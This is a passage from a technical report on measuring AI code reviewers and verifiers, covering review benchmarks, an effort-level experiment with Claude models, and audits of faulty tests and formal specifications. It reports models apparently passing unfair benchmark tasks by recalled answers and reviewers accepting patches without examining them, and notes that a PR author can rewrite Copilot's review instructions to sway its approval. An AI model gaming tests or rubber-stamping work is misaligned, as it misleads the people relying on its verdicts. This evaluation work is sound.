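Kumar (2026), in *SWE-PRBench*, takes the first approach. The benchmark contains 350 merged pull requests from 65 projects, each with at least two substantial comments by human reviewers. Kumar left out pull requests where AI tools had written more than 30% of the comments. A model reads the change and lists the problems it finds, and a judge model, GPT-5.2, compares the list with the human comments. It gives each of the model's comments one of three labels:

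- Confirmed: a human reviewer raised the same issue in the same part of the code.
- Plausible: the comment is accurate, but no human reviewer raised the issue.
- Fabricated: the comment makes a false claim or refers to code that the model never saw.

Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the 350 pull requests and measured the detection rate, which is the share of the human reviewers' issues that the model found. Kumar reports a range of 15–31%, although the individual models' results range from 21% to 31%. Between 19% and 42% of the models' comments were fabricated. All eight models scored lower overall when they saw surrounding code and test outlines as well as the change. None of them is among today's leading models.

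Like c-CRAB, this benchmark had no second group of human reviewers for comparison, so even 31% is hard to interpret. Kumar suggests, from older research, that another human reviewer might find 50–70% of the issues, but the benchmark didn't measure this. Finding a real fault that no human reviewer mentioned also doesn't raise a model's detection rate, although the "plausible" label keeps the judge from treating the comment as an invention.

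Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues take the second approach in *CodeReviewBench* (November 2026). Every day, they search GitHub's public records for merged pull requests on which an AI tool has commented, and look at what each pull request's author did next. A judge model, GPT-5 Nano, extracts the tool's suggestions, lists the problems that the author fixed after the review, and matches the two lists. Precision is the share of the tool's suggestions that the author acted on, and recall is the share of the author's fixes that the tool had suggested. If a tool makes five suggestions and the author then fixes four problems, three of which match suggestions, precision is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%.

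They have used this method to judge more than 500,000 pull requests reviewed by 18 tools. Among the 15 tools with enough data between February and April 2026, the median precision was 63.4% and the median recall was 35.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall and the second-lowest precision, so a team that cares more about missed faults would rank the tools differently from one that cares more about unnecessary comments.

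An author's fixes are an uncertain guide to whether a comment was right. More than half of the pull requests showed no human activity after the tool's review, and nobody can tell whether those authors disagreed or never looked. The benchmark excludes these by default. Some of the remaining authors may accept a harmless suggestion because doing so is quicker than arguing, or approve whatever the tool proposes. Others may agree with a comment and leave the repair for a later pull request, in which case the tool loses credit for good advice. The two benchmarks would treat the same comment quite differently:

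| The AI reviewer's comment | SWE-PRBench | CodeReviewBench |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a real fault that no human reviewer mentioned, and the author fixes it | No credit for detection | Credit |
| Points out a real fault that a human reviewer also raised, and the author postpones the repair | Credit | Counts as a bad suggestion |
| Proposes a needless new name, and the author accepts it to save time | No credit for detection | Credit |

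If everyone, including the AI reviewer, misses a fault, neither benchmark records it, so both can make a reviewer look more thorough than it is.

Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues checked their approach by giving experts 150 of the tools' comments without revealing how the authors had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% of the comments identified real issues. Tools whose comments they rated more accurate also tended to have higher precision in the benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But some tools contributed only six or seven comments. The check supports a rough ranking of the tools, but gives much less reason to trust an author's response to any single comment.

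They also compared the results with a separate set of 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 issues. The two rankings by precision were again similar, but the rankings by a score combining precision and recall had practically no correlation (−0.05). Experts listed as many problems as they could find, while code authors fixed the ones they cared about. The top-ranked tool can therefore depend on who supplies the labels.

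Some of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Most work for Martian, the company that funds and maintains the benchmark, and two others work for Greptile and Augment, which sell review tools that the benchmark scores. Greptile came second for precision in the most recent month reported. The paper discloses these ties. The code and a sample of the data are public, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

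### Does acceptance only measure taste?

A maintainer can refuse correct code because it is ugly or unfamiliar. If an evaluator labels every refused change "wrong", a verifier that accepted the code will seem to have made an error. METR's baseline gives this objection some support, because its maintainers refused about 15 of the 47 original patches, even though all 47 had passed the tests and satisfied earlier maintainers. The adjusted gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the 43-point gap may partly reflect that reviewer's standards.

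But differences over finishing touches don't explain the whole gap. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the tests and the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the original patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores. The same maintainers gave these ratings, so the lenient standard doesn't entirely remove the effect of their preferences, but a few missing finishing touches shouldn't put a patch below 80%.

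Maintainers also tolerate a lot of imperfect style in their ordinary work. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agent changes it examined, which were all meant to tidy up existing code. Many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that looks for errors and poor style. Reviewers may well be stricter in a paid study than during a busy workday.

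Some objections that look like matters of taste are predictions about future errors. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required a single function, `LOG_WARNING`, to print every warning in a program. The maintainer's rules required every line to go through the function, but for a warning several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used it only for the first line and sent the rest directly to the standard error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test of the output would pass. But if a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, only the first line will go to the file.

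For its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition has maintainers write down such rules in advance. They mark each rule as a blocker, meaning they wouldn't merge a change that fails it, or a non-blocker, which only affects the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Each maintainer also tries to write a bad solution that passes the rules and a good, unusual one that fails them, then corrects the rules. This makes the standard explicit, so other maintainers can argue with it before anyone uses it to score a patch. The benchmark also has weaknesses, since a language model applies many of the rules on code quality, the tasks are private, and Cognition sells its own coding agent. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to a new version of the benchmark.

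An evaluator can deal with much of the objection about taste by recording why people refuse a change. When measuring correctness, the evaluator should count a change as wrong only if it was refused for functional faults or broken code, and should score design separately. Reviewers should also keep looking for bugs after finding a reason to refuse. Otherwise a maintainer may send back an untidy patch without noticing that it also charges customers the wrong price.

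This kind of judgement takes time that maintainers often don't have. FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) describes a survey in which 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their reviews. A project could have time for careful, blind review of perhaps a few hundred changes, which is enough to measure another verifier's error rates but far too few to decide every merge.

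## The case for AI reviewers

A project with time for only a few hundred careful human reviews can have an AI reviewer examine every change. In a November 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at its default setting took a median of 39 seconds per patch and cost about 9 cents.

An AI reviewer can also look for faults that nobody thought to test for, by running experiments that few people would bother to run for a routine change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases, both with Claude Opus 5. When the model reviewed a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and found that the code extracted IDs from only two of nine livestream pages. For GitExtensions, it installed a development kit and ran a build to prove that a library file was missing from the published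 version.

Developers can check such objections without trusting the model. Of the 232 reviews in Shen and colleagues' experiment that rejected a patch, 216 gave an input with its output, or a command with its result. Anyone can rerun these, as they could a failing test. An acceptance is harder to check because it means only that the reviewer found nothing serious.

### What the platforms let AI reviewers decide

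Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's Copilot can count towards the approvals a project requires before a merge. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), the feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole company or a single project, and can limit it to certain files, so a team could let Copilot approve documentation but not code that handles payments. New commits cancel the approval. When the feature is off, Copilot still assesses whether a pull request is ready, but its assessment doesn't count towards the requirement.

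GitHub explains that Copilot takes a project's custom review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. The author of a change can therefore rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. A team that counts Copilot's approvals should have a person approve any edit to those instructions.

The service described in Anthropic's *Code Review* uses several agents to look for different kinds of bug, checks their findings in a further step, and posts the results as comments. It never approves or blocks a change, although a team can build its own gate from the number of serious findings. A review that crashes or times out gets the same "neutral" status as a completed one, so the gate has to distinguish between them. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, more than 150 times as much as the 9-cent reviews.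 Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but this doesn't show how many of the comments are right.

Elsewhere the rules are less settled. GitLab's *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* proposes letting the company's AI reviewer, Duo, approve changes, with a setting for whether its approval counts. Duo's comments can already block a merge in projects that require every discussion to be resolved first, and GitLab's *MR Code review* proposes an option to exempt them. In August, GitHub (2026) stopped automatically adding Copilot as a reviewer on projects that turn on its Code Quality tool, after users said the choice should be theirs.

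### What more effort buys

Many AI models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. Shen and colleagues studied how much effort a reviewer needs to catch plausible but wrong patches. They took 90 patches that agents had written for Django issues, all of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and got their first labels from the stricter SWE-ABS tests. Three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and the much cheaper Haiku) each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, for a total of 810 reviews.

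The reviewer received the issue and the project's code with the patch applied. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and couldn't see the official fix or the scoring tests. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. After the labels were rechecked, 55 patches counted as wrong and 35 as correct.

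| Model and effort | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Mean cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 64% | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 74% | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 74% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 65% | 6% | 64% | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 60% | 9% | 66% | $0.027 |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 71% | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 58% | $0.002 |
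| Haiku, medium | 64% | 20% | 58% | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 69% | $0.008 |

Only the Opus part was preregistered, meaning that Shen and colleagues filed their predictions and planned analysis publicly before the first review. They made three predictions:

- High effort accepts fewer wrong patches than low effort. This held: high effort caught 13 wrong patches that low effort missed, and low effort caught one that high effort missed.
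- Medium effort has a false acceptance rate at most 15 percentage points above that of high effort. This also held, and the two settings disagreed on only three of the 55 wrong patches.
- Medium effort costs at least 30% less than high effort. This failed, because the typical saving was 20%.

The Sonnet and Haiku results are exploratory, because Shen and colleagues never registered a plan for them and replaced the original hypotheses after seeing the data. Medium effort saved more money with these models, 39% for Sonnet and 51% for Haiku, but it also missed more of the wrong patches that high effort caught. Haiku at high effort rejected 27 of the wrong patches, compared with 29 for Opus at medium effort, and cost about 8% as much. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good, and Haiku also had twice as many false alarms and returned two unusable verdicts.

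The low false alarm rates at low effort partly result from shallow reviews, since a reviewer that accepts patches without examining them never raises a false alarm. At that setting, Opus accepted 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 12 of them happened to be correct.

Only two of Opus's 31 rejections at medium effort were false alarms, but most patches in this sample were wrong. If 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, the rate for Django, about a third of Opus's rejections would be false alarms.

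Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer as a gate, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. But their results do little to promote such gates, because no setting caught more than 55% of the wrong patches.

### When the label asks for more than the issue

In the recheck that changed 11 labels, AI agents applied the written rules, each author checked 30 of the 90 patches, and Shen made the final decisions. Under the original labels, Opus accepted 72% of wrong patches at low effort and 55% at medium and high effort, and the three predictions had the same outcomes as under the revised labels. But medium effort had slightly higher balanced accuracy than high effort under the original labels, so the choice between the two depends on which labels an evaluator trusts.

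Claude Opus 5.5 also later judged what each issue required. Besides the 32 wrong patches whose failing test may require more than the issue did, it found 14 unclear cases and only six patches that broke a clear requirement. The remaining three failed no test and had been relabelled as wrong during the recheck. At high effort, the Opus reviewer accepted 17 of the 32 but only one of the six, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable decisions.

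Without those 32 patches, the reviewer's false acceptance rate at high effort falls to 35%, or eight of 23. With so few patches left, the data no longer support either of the predictions about accuracy. Relabelling the 32 as correct would turn the reviewer's 15 rejections among them into false alarms, raising its false alarm rate from 6% to 25% and lowering its balanced accuracy from 74% to 70%.

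AI reviewers can spot a defect and still accept the patch. Across all nine settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and 111 of those reviews described the defect that the stricter test checked. Of the 27 false alarms, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares, which supports the view that AI reviewers can find errors in the standard used to judge them. However, Claude models did all of this classification and no person checked it, so the classifiers may share the reviewers' blind spots.

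### Tracing a bug back to its source

Another source of labels is the bugs that developers later found and fixed. Here nobody has to guess whether the behaviour mattered, since somebody reported it and somebody else repaired it. The difficulty is finding the change that introduced the bug. If an agent had put `>` into the discount function and a developer later restored `>=`, an evaluator would work backwards from the repair:

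1. List the lines that the repair deleted or modified, here the line with the condition.
2. Run `git blame`, a command that shows which commit (a saved set of edits) last changed each line, on the version before the repair.
3. Look up the pull request that contained that commit.
4. Restore the project to its state at the time, remove all later history, and have the AI reviewer examine that pull request without telling it that there is a bug.

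Using `git blame` to trace a repaired line back to the change that introduced the bug can identify the wrong change. If someone reformatted the line after the bug was introduced, `git blame` points to the reformatting. A repair that only adds a missing check has no old line to trace.

Two benchmarks handle these problems differently. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) takes its defects from SWE-bench's issues and fixes. It includes a defect only if it could be traced to exactly one pull request and a language model judged that a reviewer could have caught it. This left 584 of the 2,294 tasks, including 174 from SWE-bench Verified. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from 98 open-source projects. They chose the pull request responsible for most of the traced lines and kept the best-supported links. A language model then discarded 37% of these. They also collected bugs that human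 reviewers had pointed out before the merge, which need no tracing. When they checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand, 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

### Which bugs AI reviewers find

CRBugBench has 1,000 public tasks, half with bugs that people caught during review and half with bugs that surfaced after the merge. The reviewer ranks its findings by severity, and three AI judges vote on whether any of them matches the known bug. The main score is the share of bugs that appear among the top five findings.

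Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 71.9% of the bugs. It found 79.6% of those that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model in the comparison, found 47.7%. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%, but the benchmark's design credits people with every bug the original reviewers caught and none that they missed. A new group of reviewers would miss some of the bugs the original group caught and find some of the others.

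After allowing for other factors, Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were 2.6 times higher when the bug was visible in the changed lines, and 1.9 times higher for severe bugs. The odds were lower for large changes and for those that mixed code, tests and configuration. They were about half as high for pull requests that fixed another bug, perhaps because the reviewer concentrated on whether the fix worked. The programming language and the size of the project made no clear difference. The models were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing maintainability problems.

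Most failures came from misunderstanding code that the reviewer had already opened. The six strongest models looked at the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but found the bug in only 56.2%. The models could run code, but only 8% of steps across all ten did so, and most of the rest were spent reading and searching.

Some reviewers also accepted what the author had written. In a change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description were both wrong about what the code did, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code when checking the rest of the file. Running more of the code is an obvious remedy.

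More effort helped here too. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, found about 36% of the bugs at low effort and 57% at maximum effort, which cost 23 times as much. A prompt that asked for a more complete list of findings raised some models' scores by more than five points at about the same cost, but made little difference to Opus 5's score.

### Scoring noise in the comments

A reviewer can find more bugs by commenting on everything, but developers will soon stop reading. Pereira and colleagues therefore had an AI judge sort each comment into one of three groups. A bug hit identifies the known defect, a valid suggestion makes some other sound point, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or of no practical use. From these they calculated:

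- precision = bug hits ÷ all comments
- usefulness rate = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ all comments
- signal-to-noise ratio = (bug hits + valid suggestions) ÷ noise

A reviewer with one bug hit, six valid suggestions and three noisy comments has a precision of 10%, a usefulness rate of 70% and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3. The last two give the same information, since you can calculate either from the other. Precision is a harsh measure because a real bug other than the known one counts against the reviewer.

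In the first version of the benchmark, models produced more noise when they found more bugs. When GPT-5.2 had to look again for bugs it had missed, it found 32.8% of the known bugs instead of 27.0%, but its usefulness rate fell from 83.6% to 66.1%. GPT-5-mini's detection rate rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, but more than half of its comments were then noise.

The second version, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), reports the opposite. A second look improved both detection and usefulness for all four models tested, so the trade-off is far from established. This version used three AI judges instead of one, and they differed in how readily they called a comment useful. Every reviewer got its highest usefulness rate from GPT-5.4 and its lowest from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The judges' main instructions were also lenient, reserving the noise label for comments that were really annoying or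 unhelpful. Usefulness rates are therefore best used to compare reviewers scored by the same judge.

A usefulness rate should be reported with a detection rate. Google's Gemini Code Assist had a usefulness rate of 78.0% in CR-Bench-v2 but found only 8.1% of the known defects. If a team asked its developers whether the tool's comments were helpful, they would probably say yes, even though the tool would still miss most of the serious bugs.

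### Why the detection rates can't be compared

The best reviewer found about a third of the known defects in CR-Bench-v2 and more than 70% in CRBugBench. Neither figure is a general measure of how well AI reviews code, because the tasks, the reviewers and the definition of success all differ:

| | Source of the defects | What counts as success | Could the best reviewer run code? | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
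| CRBugBench | Human review comments and later fixes | One of the top five findings matches the bug | Yes | 71.9% |
| CR-Bench-v2 | Later fixes only | Any comment matches the bug | No | 33.7% |
| Effort experiment | Patches labelled wrong, mostly by stricter tests | The reviewer rejects the patch | Yes | 54.5% |

GPT-5-mini was tested on both benchmarks. With a second look, it found 33.7% of the defects in CR-Bench-v2, the best result on that benchmark. In CRBugBench, it found 33.4% of the bugs that surfaced after the merge, the closest equivalent to those defects, and 54.7% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. The similarity between 33.7% and 33.4% may be partly luck, because the model could explore the project only in CRBugBench. Still, newer models and the inclusion of bugs that people had also found seem to explain much of why CRBugBench's headline figure is higher.

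The same set of reviews can score differently depending on how success is defined. At high effort, Opus rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches in the effort experiment. It described the tested defect in 22 of those rejections and in 14 of the reviews that accepted the patch. By the standard of the two bug benchmarks, those 36 descriptions count as detections, a rate of 65%, but as a gate Opus stopped only 55% of the wrong patches.

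Neither benchmark includes changes known to be sound, so neither can give a false alarm rate.

### Could the model remember the official fix?

A model that saw SWE-bench's fixes in training may compare a patch with the fix it remembers, in which case its score would be weak evidence of how well it reviews new code. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving Opus the text of each issue, but no code or tools, and asking it to write the official fix. They counted how many of the fix's changed lines it reproduced, leaving out any that appeared in the issue.

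Opus reproduced 67% of these lines, and all of them for 38 of 67 issues, so the objection is right that it can recall many of the fixes. But that recall didn't seem to make it a better reviewer. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully recalled, compared with 27% where it recalled only part of the fix. The acceptance rate was also higher for fully recalled fixes at low and high effort.

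One possible explanation is that the model recognises the issue and accepts a patch that resembles the fix it remembers, without checking the details. The fully recalled issues may also have been harder to review for some other reason. A second run of the test moved nine of the 67 issues into a different group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Nobody ran the test on Sonnet or Haiku.

For a more direct check, Yang and colleagues collected 800 more tasks from two large private projects at one company, which the models can't have seen in training. Performance fell by up to 25.5%. These bugs were also harder, since only 22.8% were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. That difference explained a fifth of the drop. Unfamiliar code, missing knowledge of the company's systems and the lack of remembered fixes could all have contributed to the rest. Yang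 and colleagues advise teams to build the same kind of benchmark from their own repaired bugs, which would show how a reviewer performs on the code it will judge.

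## When the specification is wrong

A benchmark of repaired bugs, like every other measure so far, depends on somebody's account of what the code should have done. If that account is wrong, more checking may not help. For example, a price in the shop's contracts might apply to orders of 100 units or more, but be written in the issue as applying to orders "over 100 units". If one agent writes the code from the issue, another writes the tests from it, and an AI reviewer checks both against it, all three will agree on the wrong price for an order of exactly 100 units. Another check would catch the mistake only if it used a different source, such as the contracts or the manager who set the prices.

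The same mistake can spoil an evaluation. If the tests that supply the reference labels are wrong, the evaluator will count some of the verifier's correct verdicts as errors and some of its errors as correct.

### Four faults and the errors they cause

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of a coding benchmark, distinguishes four kinds of fault:

- Tests stricter than the stated requirement. An issue for Pylint asked for type hints to appear in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.
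- A requirement left unstated. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems in the same function. The benchmark task built from it describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- Tests that check too little. A suite that tries only orders of 50 and 150 units accepts the discount function with `>`.
- A statement that misleads. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task for the OpenLibrary project that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

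When merging depends on tests, the first two faults cause false alarms, because the tests block changes that do everything the issue asked for. Tests that check too little cause false acceptances. A reviewer who trusts a misleading statement can make both errors, accepting changes that follow the statement and rejecting changes that do what people wanted.

The effect reverses when the tests supply the labels for scoring another verifier. If an overly strict test labels a correct change "wrong", an AI reviewer that accepts the change appears to have made a false acceptance. If a test that checks too little labels a wrong change "correct", a reviewer that rejects the change appears to have raised a false alarm.

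The earlier example had 1,000 changes, 150 of them wrong, and a verifier that accepted 40% of the wrong changes and rejected 10% of the correct ones. The table shows what happens to its measured error rates if 50 labels are wrong and the verifier treats those changes like any others of their true kind:

| Labels | Example verifier: false acceptances | Example verifier: false alarms | Perfect verifier: false acceptances | Perfect verifier: false alarms |
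|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 40% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 correct changes labelled "wrong" | 52.5% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 50 wrong changes labelled "correct" | 40% | 12.8% | 0% | 5.6% |

Strict tests do more damage here because there are fewer wrong changes than correct ones, so mislabeling 50 correct changes as wrong distorts the smaller group more. Even a perfect verifier would appear to accept a quarter of the wrong changes. The original labels in the effort experiment had the same problem.

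### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it created the benchmark in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, it reported on a second check of 138 of those tasks. It chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault they found. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 the tests were too strict, in 26 they checked for something the issue left out, and seven had other problems.

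The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. OpenAI had picked tasks that a good model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests probably don't reject many correct patches, but they may well accept wrong ones. An audit that starts from failures will tend to find strict tests and miss lax ones. This fits the results of SWE-ABS, whose strengthened tests rejected at least one previously successful patch on about half of the 500 tasks.

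Faulty tasks can also reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later audited that benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

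- Agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
- Five software engineers reviewed each task. They first formed their own view from the problem statement, the tests and the official fix, and could then consult the filter's analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

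OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole public benchmark, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If the filter missed some faults, the true share is higher. The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so an evaluator who relies on agents alone may miss many of the tests that let wrong changes through.

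The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the agents' count, 23.3% of the tasks had a main fault other than weak tests, which left 76.7% without such a fault. The best model scored higher than that, so it must have passed some tasks whose tests or instructions were unfair. It may have guessed or memorized what the tests required.

One person's audit of the entire benchmark, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable because the issue was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow, which is roughly in line with OpenAI's result. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. It would include the audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any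 cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially useful for evaluating verifiers, because it shows how much of a measured error rate comes from the labels.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Formal specifications remove the ambiguity of ordinary language, but they can still be wrong. They usually consist of a precondition *P*, which defines the inputs the code must handle, and a postcondition *Q*, which defines the right outputs for those inputs. A proof establishes that for every input *x* that satisfies *P*, the code's output *y* satisfies *Q*(*x*, *y*).

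Suppose the postcondition for the discount function requires only that the total is never more than *n* × *p*. Code that never gives a discount has a valid proof, and so does code that always charges nothing. If the precondition accidentally requires *n* to be both above and below 100, no order satisfies it, so every program has a valid proof. The opposite mistake is to write a specification that no program can satisfy, so every correct change raises a false alarm.

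Such mistakes are common even in careful work. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, wrote formal specifications in Lean by hand for 161 small programming problems. Each took about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited the benchmark with three AI agents and found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings one by one and accepted them all. These are four of the faulty specifications:

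| Task | Fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a list is a palindrome and its sum is at most *w* | Defines when the answer must be "false", but never when it must be "true" | A program that always answers "false" passes |
| Calculate the area of a triangle | Missing brackets cancel the requirement for any base other than zero | For a base of 2 and a height of 3, an answer of 999 passes |
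| Encrypt a message | Shifts the letters the wrong way | The specification demands decryption |
| Calculate a remainder modulo *p* | Treats "*p* is positive" as something the program must ensure | No program passes, because *p* can be zero |

The palindrome specification was one of the paper's showcase examples of how a specification can avoid giving away the solution. Of the 80 cases, 48 were mistakes in expressing the idea in Lean, such as writing "and" instead of "if … then", and 21 were misreadings of the problem.

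The audit found most of these faults by having a model write its own specification without seeing the official one. The model then tried to prove the two equivalent. When it couldn't, it looked for an input on which they differed and gave an argument for which one was wrong. Sosso and colleagues note that an earlier check, which tried the specifications on automatically generated inputs, had flagged only 18. A team can do the same by having two people or models formalise a requirement separately and examining every case where the results disagree.

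### Testing a formal statement

A specification can have tests of its own. It should admit valid inputs and correct outputs, and exclude invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For the discount function at a price of 1 per unit, four cases are enough to expose four different mistakes:

| Case | The statement should | A faulty statement that this case exposes |
|---|---|---|
| An order of 100 units | Admit the input | Orders must be below 100 units |
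| An order of −5 units | Exclude the input | Any whole number of units is valid |
| 100 units for 90 | Accept the output | Orders of up to 100 units cost full price |
| 100 units for 100 | Reject the output | The total is at most *n* × *p* |

An evaluator can test a specification by running programs already known to be correct or wrong. The evaluator checks that the specification accepts the correct program's outputs and rejects any incorrect outputs from the wrong programs. This is mutation testing applied to the specification, and it doesn't require a proof.

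*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides such cases for 189 Lean tasks, with a median of five that the specification should accept and 12 that it should reject. One task removes the element at position *k* from a list, counting from zero, so *k* must be smaller than the length of the list. If a model's specification requires *k* to be smaller than the length minus one, a test that removes the last element exposes the mistake. If the specification allows *k* to equal the length, a test with *k* = 5 on a five-element list exposes it.

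Researchers call these properties "soundness" and "completeness", but they disagree about which is which. For preconditions, Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it admits every valid input, while *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it excludes every invalid input. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls a specification sound if it doesn't reject valid code. An evaluation report is clearer if it states separately how often specifications admit too much and how often they exclude too much.

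Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where contestants can try to break each other's solutions with difficult inputs, known as hacks. The hacks provided realistic invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which are much harder to collect than correct examples. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but only 57.8% of its specifications also rejected everything they should. An evaluator who tested only valid examples would have missed the specifications that accepted too much.

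Writing the code is often easier than specifying it. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. Each problem had a single right output for each input. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also judged its own specifications poorly, approving 49 of 191 that had failed a test.

### What the benchmark scores mean

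The three benchmarks give very different impressions of how well AI models write specifications, partly because they judge the answers differently:

| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 189 | Matches the reference specification, by proof or by tests | o3, 52.3% (2025) |
| CLEVER | 161 | A proof of equivalence to the reference specification | Claude Opus 4.6, 41.6% (2026) |
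| Verus-SpecGym | 581 | Passes every acceptance and rejection test | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.8% (2026) |

None of these is among today's leading models. The CLEVER score also reflects the benchmark more than Claude's ability. Over three runs, Claude wrote specifications that the audit considered valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but Claude could prove equivalence to the official specification for only 67. Most of the others failed because the official specification was wrong or the problem had more than one reasonable reading. Two specifications can also pass CLEVER's equivalence test merely because no program can satisfy either of them, and the audit found two such cases.

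Failures in the scoring software can look like faulty specifications too. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the VERINA and CLEVER tasks in four configurations. On VERINA, 469 specifications hadn't passed the tests, but in 357 of those cases the scoring software had reported an error of its own. The records for the other 112 didn't contain enough evidence to confirm a fault. Counting all 469 as bad specifications would have been badly wrong, so an evaluation needs a separate category for "could not be measured".

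Preconditions need particular attention because automatic checks can miss errors in them. Nair and colleagues deliberately wrote a specification that scored 100% on the output tests but excluded every input it was supposed to cover. In *AuXSpec* (2026), two experts reviewed 100 AI-written specifications that had passed automatic checks and found 10 errors, all in the preconditions. The checks had missed them because random inputs rarely fall on the boundary of a missing condition. For the discount function, a random order between 1 and 10,000 units has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exactly 100.

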